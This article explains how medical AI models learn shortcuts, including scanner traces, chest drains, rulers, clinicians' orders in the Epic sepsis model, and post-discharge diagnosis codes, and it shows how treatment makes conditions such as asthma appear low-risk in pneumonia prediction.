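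The team also tested more innocent explanations for the networks' poor performance on outside films. Simpler networks did no better. Counting Spanish films as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID did not help either, so the networks were not failing only on patients whose lungs looked normal. The networks could have learned something real, because when the team trained a program to make negative films resemble positive ones, the program altered the lungs as well as the markers.

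DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID. They found that about half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals, and they argue that shortcuts also explain part of the remaining half, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed through the chest from the front or the back, at outside hospitals too. This makes the conclusion plausible, but they did not measure how much the COVID networks gained from these two shortcuts. When the paper appeared in a journal, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) described the models as ignoring clinically significant signs, which goes a little further than the evidence.

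How a dataset is put together seems to strongly affect whether it contains shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked four collections of COVID X-rays and found that differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in the other three, which medical professionals had curated.

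### Drains, ink and rulers

The mark a machine leaves on an image depends on where the patient was scanned. Some images also show how a doctor treated the patient. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air escapes into the space around the lung, and doctors often insert a tube through the chest wall to drain it. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after the tube was inserted, to check on the treatment. The tube is far easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to look for the tube.

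Suppose that, of 100 chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, 60 also show a drain. A network detects the collapsed lung in all 60 of these and in 10 of the other 40. Its overall detection rate is 70%, but it is only 25% among untreated patients, the ones a doctor needs help with.

Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal that it relies on chest drains, because doctors there drain collapsed lungs too. Unlike the scanner shortcuts, which failed when the network was moved, a drain shortcut can work across hospitals and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which hospitals everywhere use for patients who cannot be moved.

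Skin images can include rulers or ink marks that doctors added when they suspected cancer but had not confirmed it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) reviews two cases. One model was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. Surgical ink, which D'Amour and colleagues also use as an example, raised another model's melanoma scores and led to more false alarms.

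A model that relied on rulers in photos would give too many warnings at a clinic that measured every mole, and perhaps too few to someone photographing a mole at home.

### Beer and refried beans

The images in all these studies also contained some real evidence of the disease, so it is hard to say how well a model could do without any. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose tasks for which a knee X-ray should contain almost no real evidence. They trained networks on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, to predict whether patients avoided beer and whether they avoided refried beans.

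ZME Science reports that the networks were 73% accurate for beer and 63% accurate for beans. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many patients were in each group. The networks appear to have used differences in equipment and clinical site, which can correlate with diet. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers found that a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Standardising the images beforehand did not remove these patterns.

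Some of the network's accuracy may have come from something other than differences between clinics. If it can infer a patient's sex from a knee image, as other networks can from a chest image, it has a real but indirect clue about who drinks beer. The experiment is still a useful warning about claimed discoveries. If a network predicted an unknown early sign of arthritis with the same accuracy, it would look like a breakthrough because the result would seem plausible.

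### Scanner traces since 2025

In newer studies, researchers have had more control over the correlation. Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025), in *SpurBreast*, built training sets from the MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients at one hospital. The task was to classify single slices of a scan by whether they showed a tumour. In one training set, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field, and every slice without one from a 3-tesla scanner. People cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye.

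Two networks, one an older design and one a newer transformer, scored 99% on validation data with the same pattern, but 52% and 55% on 150 randomly chosen patients. Networks trained on randomly chosen patients scored at least 77% on such a test.

Won and colleagues also made other facts about the patients match the label perfectly in training, and this hurt test accuracy much less than matching the scanner did. Accuracy was 71% to 72% when ethnicity matched the label, 69% to 71% for menopause and 74% to 77% for the type of surgery. These facts predicted the training label as well as the scanner did, but they were presumably harder to extract from a slice. This agrees with the work on availability by Hermann and colleagues. It also suggests that scanner traces are a greater concern than many patient traits, at least in MRI.

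No real hospital would divide its patients so neatly. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested weaker correlations in photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that fires laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. They compared four machines of the same make and model, each with its own quirks, such as broken sensors, ring-shaped noise or a slightly different laser output.

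Their classifiers used scans of 295 people, taken on two of the machines. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They first corrected the images for the known faults. A network could still tell the two machines apart perfectly, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 when given only a patch of tissue three millimetres square. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

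The original studies had scanned patients and healthy volunteers in similar proportions on both machines. The researchers created correlations between illness and machine by leaving some people out, and measured them with the phi coefficient, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. Networks trained with no correlation treated both machines alike, but bias was already visible at 0.25. If half the people are ill and each machine scans half of them, a coefficient of 0.25 means 62.5% of those scanned on one machine are ill and 37.5% of those on the other. Chance could produce such a gap in a small study. At a perfect correlation, the networks' answers depended entirely on the machine.

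The two machines were different versions of the same model, and only one was certified for sale in Europe, so two truly identical machines might be harder to tell apart. The bias also appeared when Bender and colleagues repeated the work with a transformer.

Tissue slides go through even more steps than scans do, since a laboratory cuts and stains the tissue, a scanner digitises it and a pathologist grades it. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, note that models for prostate biopsies have often done worse on slides from outside laboratories. Some of that drop may come from the grading rather than the model, because pathologists at different sites grade the same tissue differently. They plan to have one lead pathologist regrade a sample from every site, to separate the effect of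 changing scanners from the effect of changing graders.

*ShortKit-ML* points out that a shortcut in a foundation model, a large pretrained network, can spread to every tool developers build on it. A shortcut may also barely show in the scores. *Mask of Truth* (2025) hid different parts of medical images and found strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. For eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, comparing the scores revealed no shortcut, though the networks might still have been using the wrong features within the right region.

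Scanning everyone on the same machine can also produce spurious correlations, because the machine changes over time. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out, membranes age and engineers update software. If a clinic scans all its patients in the spring and its healthy volunteers in the autumn, the state of the machine will predict who is ill.

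## What do models of hospital records learn from doctors' orders?

Unlike an X-ray, an electronic health record lists many staff decisions as separate entries, such as which blood test a doctor ordered and when, and which drug the doctor then prescribed. A model trained on these records can use the decisions directly.

A blood test adds at least two facts to a patient's record. The order shows that somebody thought the test was worth doing, and the result measures the patient's blood. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call the order clinician-initiated data. They use the same term for prescriptions, referrals, diagnoses and procedures, but not for test results. The term also excludes anything routine for a group of patients, such as a test that everyone on a ward has each morning, because it doesn't reflect a suspicion about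 a particular patient.

The hour of a test can show whether it was routine, as with the blood tests in the kidney model that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues note that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts are, on average, more likely to be alive three years later than patients with normal counts who were tested at unusual hours.

### When the order predicts better than the result

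Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how often the ordering of a laboratory test is associated with survival. They studied 272 common tests in the records of all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. For 174 of the tests, they also compared how accurately the result and the timing predicted survival, where timing meant the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors had ordered the test. Timing was more accurate for 118 of these tests (68%).

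With so many patients, even a very weak association can be statistically significant, so the 86% figure shows that orders are nearly always informative, but not how informative they are. The comparison with test values is stronger evidence, but it doesn't mean that results are of little use to a doctor, who reads several of them together and knows why each test was necessary.

Even the amount of data in a record can give a model a good deal of information about how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, using the scale on which anaesthetists grade a patient's general health. Patients in class 4, who have a life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on about 5 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly 7 times as many. Gaps are also informative,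 because a missing result often means that nobody was worried enough to order the test. Researchers who leave out patients with too little data therefore end up with a sicker sample.

### Predicting death from the bill

A hospital bill lists what staff did for a patient but not the results, so researchers can use bills to test how well a model does with little besides the staff's actions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues print one heart attack patient's first-day charges, which include a heart tracing, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The bill doesn't give the troponin level, but anyone who knows hospitals could guess the diagnosis from the charges.

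The researchers trained neural networks on 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 US hospitals. The inputs were demographic details, information available at admission, and the charges from the day of admission. They compared the results with the best published scores of models that others had trained on the full records of 216,221 patients, including notes, vital signs and test results.

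| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the gap modest and point out that their networks could have much less data to work with. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the networks had half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data. But the gap is not so small for deaths, where the full-record models made less than half as many ranking errors. Their AUROC of 0.95 means they ranked 5% of pairs wrongly, while the networks, at 0.89, ranked 11% wrongly.

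The comparison is also indirect. The two groups of models covered different patients at different hospitals, and a good score from charges does not prove that the full-record models relied on the same information. The full-record models may have used the test results. Some of the 0.89 also came from information other than doctors' decisions, because demographic and provider details alone accounted for most of the predictive signal, and doctors do not decide facts such as a patient's age. The scores are most useful as a baseline. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that developers should beat them before claiming that a model can guide doctors.

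In another test, a network trained only on heart attack patients predicted those patients' outcomes better than the network trained on all patients. The researchers suggest that the same order means different things in different contexts. Aspirin, for instance, is standard after a heart attack, so the lack of an aspirin order may help predict outcomes for heart attack patients but not for a patient with a broken leg.

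A model that relies on orders could also mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor orders a troponin test for a patient with chest pain, the result is normal, and the doctor rules out a heart attack. The model may still report a high risk because the doctor ordered the test. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, and those orders could raise the score further. Doctors would also be ordering tests in response to the model, which they did not do when the developers collected the training data, so the model would have caused a distribution shift.

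### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case in a product that hospitals use involves sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, and Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of US patients, supplies a program meant to warn doctors a few hours sooner. Every 20 minutes, the original version gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 using a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries from the record. One of those entries was antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they already think have an infection.

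In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that Epic's sepsis model ranked patients correctly only 63% of the time, much less often than Epic claimed in its information sheet. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic built the model. Its developers identified cases from billing data and treated the time when a clinician intervened as the start of sepsis. Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

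*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model could identify patients before doctors did. The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Records do not show when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so they used the time of the first order that suggests it: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a test for lactate, which can rise in severe infection. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

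For each stay, the researchers took the highest score up to a chosen moment, because an alert goes off the first time the score crosses the hospital's threshold. They then moved that moment earlier.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
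| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is a poor measure of early warning because it includes scores from after the patients had met the criteria. Before treatment, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of the patients it flagged at that stage had sepsis, which was about the same as the rate among all the patients.

The AUROC was 0.61 when the researchers used only the model's scores from before doctors ordered fluids, but 0.53 when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Doctors may order a culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the model was apparently picking up that suspicion. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's authors, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has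 sepsis".

A simpler explanation is that the model has less data early in a stay. Patients who developed sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues divided these patients into five groups by how many orders they had when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse before treatment than before patients met the criteria, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

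They also built a baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the baseline didn't use orders, most of its drop presumably came from having earlier and scarcer data. The extra 0.06 in the Epic model's drop is therefore a better guide to how much that model depended on orders than the full 0.15, but it is only a rough one because the two models differed in other ways.

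The scoring method may explain part of both drops. For patients with sepsis, the researchers could use only the scores from before treatment, which often covered just a few hours. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, and if all their scores counted, they had many more chances of a high one. This would help explain how a model could do slightly worse than guessing. The model would still give poor early warning, since only one in five patients with sepsis had a score that crossed the alert threshold before a doctor acted.

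### Do the warnings help anyway?

In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner without any increase in their use.

The 44% comes from *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, in which Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) compared a single centre before and after it began using the score. They describe the study as hypothesis generating and call for a more rigorous one.

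The 40 minutes matches the result of a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, described in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, gives the results for the trial's 598 patients with sepsis. Patients got their first antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arriving when the warning was on and also notified a pharmacist, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. They also spent slightly longer alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days, a median of 24.1 days instead of 22.5.

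These results are compatible with those of Kamran and colleagues, because a warning that only repeats a doctor's suspicion can still speed up treatment if it also alerts a pharmacist who can get the drug ready. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told Case Western Reserve University that recent studies had assessed the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it. His point is fair, but the trial could not separate the effect of the score from the effect of notifying a pharmacist. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

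Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and still between 0.80 and 0.90 for only those scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new model outperformed the old one at every site.

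The small drop is good evidence that the new version does not need those orders as inputs, but weaker evidence that it finds patients whom doctors would miss. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and the patient then received antibiotics, so patients with unnoticed sepsis counted as not having it. A model that predicted which patients doctors were about to suspect of having sepsis would also do well on this test. The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders used to define cases, although sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model was introduced.

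The test also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site. These patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against relying on the scores. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

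Scores from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define sepsis differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one locally trained model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition. Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

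A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports a much larger benefit. It compared 86,884 hospital stays at one health system before clinicians could see Epic's scores with 14,254 stays in the four months afterwards, from late August to late December 2024. The researchers trained models on the earlier records to estimate what would have happened in those four months without the scores. They expected 1.82% of patients to die, and 1.21% did. Antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with an expected 47.0%.

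That would be a third fewer deaths from all causes. Sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the warnings would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths, which is hard to believe. Other changes at the hospitals probably account for much of the difference. The study had no control group, and it covered only four months, leaving out most of the winter, when respiratory infections are common. The estimate of expected deaths could also be wrong. If the models behind it relied on doctors' orders, and the warnings changed what doctors ordered, the models would no longer have fit the new records.

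### Codes that staff assign after the patient has gone

Researchers call this problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs include information that exists only because somebody already knew or suspected the outcome. With sepsis, the inputs reveal a doctor's suspicion, which exists while the patient is still in hospital, but some published models use information that nobody has until the patient has left.

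The usual source is diagnosis codes from the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which US hospitals use for billing. Staff can revise the codes during a stay and finalise them only after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, the only available diagnosis is abdominal pain. A model that uses the final codes also receives the codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest.

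To show how much this helps, Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions and 8,417 deaths. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used vital signs, laboratory results and other data from the same records.

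The most heavily weighted codes explain the score. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. Brain death is almost the same as the outcome being predicted. The palliative care code records a decision that doctors and families often make because they expect a death. That code and the code for a do-not-resuscitate order also ranked near the top in two other types of model.

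One of the models gave surprising weight to the code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such a minor injury only when the patient has nothing worse to document, so the code is a sign that the patient is at low risk. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits the other evidence that models can use staff's decisions about what to record.

The researchers then reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current hospital stay, 37 (40%) used diagnosis codes from the same stay. The documentation of both databases warns against this. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders can't check, but they have no direct evidence.

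They also did not estimate how much the codes had inflated each of the 37 results. The effect may have been small in some, since doctors would have known about many conditions, such as diabetes, when the patient arrived. But picking out those codes afterwards is difficult. Hospitals flag conditions that were present on admission, but they add the flags after assigning the codes, so the flags also rely on hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data that the record system had stored by then.

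### Measuring a model's reliance on orders

Some developers now run these checks on their own systems. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a program that estimates every five minutes whether a patient in cardiac intensive care is likely to deteriorate. It reached an AUROC of 0.816 on 5,049 MIMIC-IV patients not used in training. With only the 29 inputs that recorded how staff had documented and managed the patient, and no physiological measurements, the AUROC was still 0.767. But removing those 29 inputs from the full model lowered the AUROC by only 0.007.

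Both numbers are needed to understand the system. Traces of staff decisions were nearly enough to produce its score, but it could do almost as well without them because the other inputs supplied much of the same information. The billing study by Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could show only the first of these findings. Boulanger's second number may still understate the role of staff decisions, since nurses and doctors take some physiological measurements only when they are worried.

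Missing values need a separate check because developers often fill a gap with a typical value and add a marker showing which values are real. A model can learn from these markers which tests doctors ordered. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, tried to hide this information. Using only 39 routine tests, they trained a network on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer, to predict which of 162 complications each patient would develop within two years. More than half of the possible values were missing, so a second network estimated them, and the researchers marked every value as present. The predicting network could still use the number and spacing of a patient's test days, but it had no markers showing which tests were done.

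The full model had an average AUROC of 0.734. A model that used only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649, so the amount of testing alone was quite informative. To test whether the full model relied on this, the researchers scrambled which test each value belonged to, which left the amount of testing unchanged. The AUROC fell to 0.57. It should have stayed nearer 0.65 if the model had relied mainly on how often doctors tested a patient, although scrambled inputs can also lower a network's performance for reasons unrelated to testing frequency.

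A test done shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it. Lübberstedt and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation without any complications that staff had recorded within 90 days of the last test. The AUROC for death barely changed, and for the other groups of complications it fell by 0.03 to 0.06. Some of that fall came from excluding patients whose complications recur, so the model probably relied on investigations already under way less than the fall suggests.

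They also trained a version without the estimated values. It did as well as the full model on other patients from Munich, but its AUROC was 0.021 lower on MIMIC-IV and 0.015 lower on a US myeloma registry. These results would be expected if the version without estimates had learned the Munich hospital's testing habits from which values were missing, although the estimates may simply have given the full model better data.

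## Why can a dangerous condition look safe to a model?

Doctors' orders can help a model recognise which patients are ill, but their treatments can hide how dangerous a condition is. When a treatment works, fewer of the patients who receive it die, so a model fitted to the hospital's records will predict a low risk for those patients, even if their condition would kill many of them without treatment.

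### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for people who don't need a hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, explain that such a model should very rarely recommend home treatment for someone who needs hospital care.

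*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But the rule matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient.

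Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, gives a more cautious account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). When the team asked its doctors about the rule, they said hospitals probably admitted most asthmatics immediately, possibly to intensive care. Asthmatics also probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The well-known explanation therefore seems to rest on the doctors' judgement rather than a count of who received which treatment.

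Poor record-keeping could produce a similar pattern. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* describes 18,715 pneumonia cases from the late 1990s in which the apparently healthiest patients died almost twice as often as those in the next risk class. Many turned out to be much sicker than their records suggested. When a patient died in the emergency department, staff had spent little time recording symptoms, so the patient's record looked like a healthy person's. If staff in the earlier study also failed to record asthma in patients who died quickly, asthma would have looked safer than it was.

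Caruana and colleagues were sure that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could set to zero or make positive.

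### How treatment changes the observed risk

Let x stand for a patient's recorded condition, p(x) for the chance that such a patient receives a treatment, and r₁(x) and r₀(x) for the risk of death with and without it. The death rate in the records is then

observed risk = p(x) × r₁(x) + (1 − p(x)) × r₀(x)

A model trained on the records estimates this mixture. Here is an invented example in which the treatment is immediate intensive care:

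| | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 95% | 5.75% |
| No asthma | 10% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

For asthmatics, the observed risk is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%. For the others, it is 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 10% = 9%. Asthma doubles an untreated patient's risk, yet asthmatics die less often. A model that predicts 5.75% and 9% is correct, and an insurer could use its predictions unchanged. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home the asthmatics, whose risk without treatment is 20%, about three and a half times what the model predicted.

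In this example, asthma looks safer only because doctors treat more than 73% of asthmatics. If they treated asthmatics as rarely as they treat other patients, 17% of asthmatics would die, and a model would learn that asthma is dangerous.

Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the mixture a risk "under current care". They point out that a high risk under current care is also a poor guide to treatment, because it doesn't show whether more aggressive treatment would help.

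### Editing the pattern out

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve that shows a doctor how the predicted risk changes with a feature such as age or temperature. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of features. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

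The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Doctors can delete the term for such a condition, or redraw it so that the condition raises the predicted risk, without retraining the rest of the model.

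Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem. Other entries, such as wheezing, partly reveal who has asthma, so a retrained model could presumably recover some of the pattern from them. Keeping asthma in the data puts more of the pattern in a term that people can see and edit.

Editing has limits, though. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give asthmatics a predicted risk of about 9%, still less than half of the 20% they would face at home. To get closer, a doctor would have to redraw the term using knowledge from outside the records. Doctors are also likely to question only the terms that look wrong. If treatment had cut the death rate for some condition from 20% to 12%, the condition would still look dangerous, and doctors might not notice that the model underestimated the risk without treatment.

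### Jumps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result crosses a round number. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, used this habit to look for treatment effects in death rates.

As a blood measurement rises, the risk without treatment (r₀) and the risk with treatment (r₁) should both change smoothly. If the chance of treatment suddenly increases at some level, the observed risk drops there by that increase multiplied by the benefit of treatment, r₀ − r₁. Suppose that at a reading of 100, patients have a 12% risk untreated and a 7% risk treated, and that doctors treat 10% of patients just below 100 and 90% of those just above. The observed risk falls from 11.5% to 7.5% at 100, although patients on either side are almost equally ill. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the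 observed risk may instead rise to a peak and then decline, so that the sickest patients seem safer than moderately ill ones.

Lengerich and colleagues fitted additive models and searched the curves automatically for jumps and peaks. To test for a jump, they compared how well the curve fitted the data with the jump and with a straight line in its place. They did not search for dips, because a dip usually marks the healthy range of a measurement.

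They applied this method to three versions of the Boston hospital database MIMIC, which together cover about three decades of intensive care. Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 milliequivalents per litre. In all three versions, the risk of death rose as sodium went above 145, as doctors would expect, but began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The researchers also checked recorded treatments in the newest version and found that patients received more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where the risk fell.

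Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the newest version, risk was highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply above that, more steeply than in the previous version. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6.

Other traces of thresholds, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, became smoother over the years, while a jump at 80 remained. The researchers take the smoothing as a sign that care improved, which is plausible, although the patients may also have changed.

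The treatment records support the idea that treatment caused the drops, but they don't prove it. The models adjusted for other recorded risk factors, but patients with very high creatinine may differ in ways that the records miss. For example, many people on long-term dialysis have very high creatinine even when they are stable. The first jump in dialysis use also comes at a creatinine level of 3, where the risk is near its highest, so dialysis can't easily explain the whole curve. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that establishing cause would take prospective studies, and that some jumps may reflect sparse data.

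One example from the old pneumonia records fits the theory less well. The risk of death jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. If doctors started a helpful treatment at that point, the risk should have gone down. The treatment may have been harmful when given that early, or the jump may have been unrelated to treatment.

The researchers also suggest that more patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the care that the sickest receive. That is a reasonable hypothesis for a trial, but the curve can't confirm it because few moderately ill patients received that care, so the records contain little information about how it would affect them.

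### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A doctor who is deciding whether to treat somebody needs separate estimates of r₁ and r₀. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. Van Geloven and colleagues show that changing the entry for treatment from "yes" to "no" in an ordinary model can give badly wrong estimates. They used PREDICT, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk was 15%. When they changed the medication entry to "no", her predicted risk fell to 11%.

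The drugs almost certainly don't cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe them to people who already have high blood pressure, and the model's inputs don't include that diagnosis. Training a model only on people who don't take the drugs would again give a risk of around 11%, because those people tend to be healthier.

Leaving treatment out of the model doesn't solve the problem either. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts cardiovascular risk over ten years. Its developers didn't account for statins that people began taking during those years, so someone may have a low predicted risk because similar people later took statins, which lowered their risk.

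Estimating r₁ and r₀ from ordinary records requires three assumptions:

- Exchangeability: among patients who are alike in the recorded respects, those who were treated and those who were not would have had the same average outcomes under the same treatment. This fails if doctors acted on an impression that they did not write down.
- Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each option.
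- Consistency: the treatment means much the same thing for everyone. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* gives the counterexample of a single label that covers different doses, durations and starting times.

The pneumonia project could not meet the second assumption. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that predicted deaths among hospital patients, to help doctors choose between hospital and home. The records contained nobody treated at home, so they could not show how anyone would fare there, with or without asthma. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model, which identifies pneumonia patients who are unlikely to deteriorate or die. All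 of these patients were in hospital, so "low risk" means low risk with hospital care.

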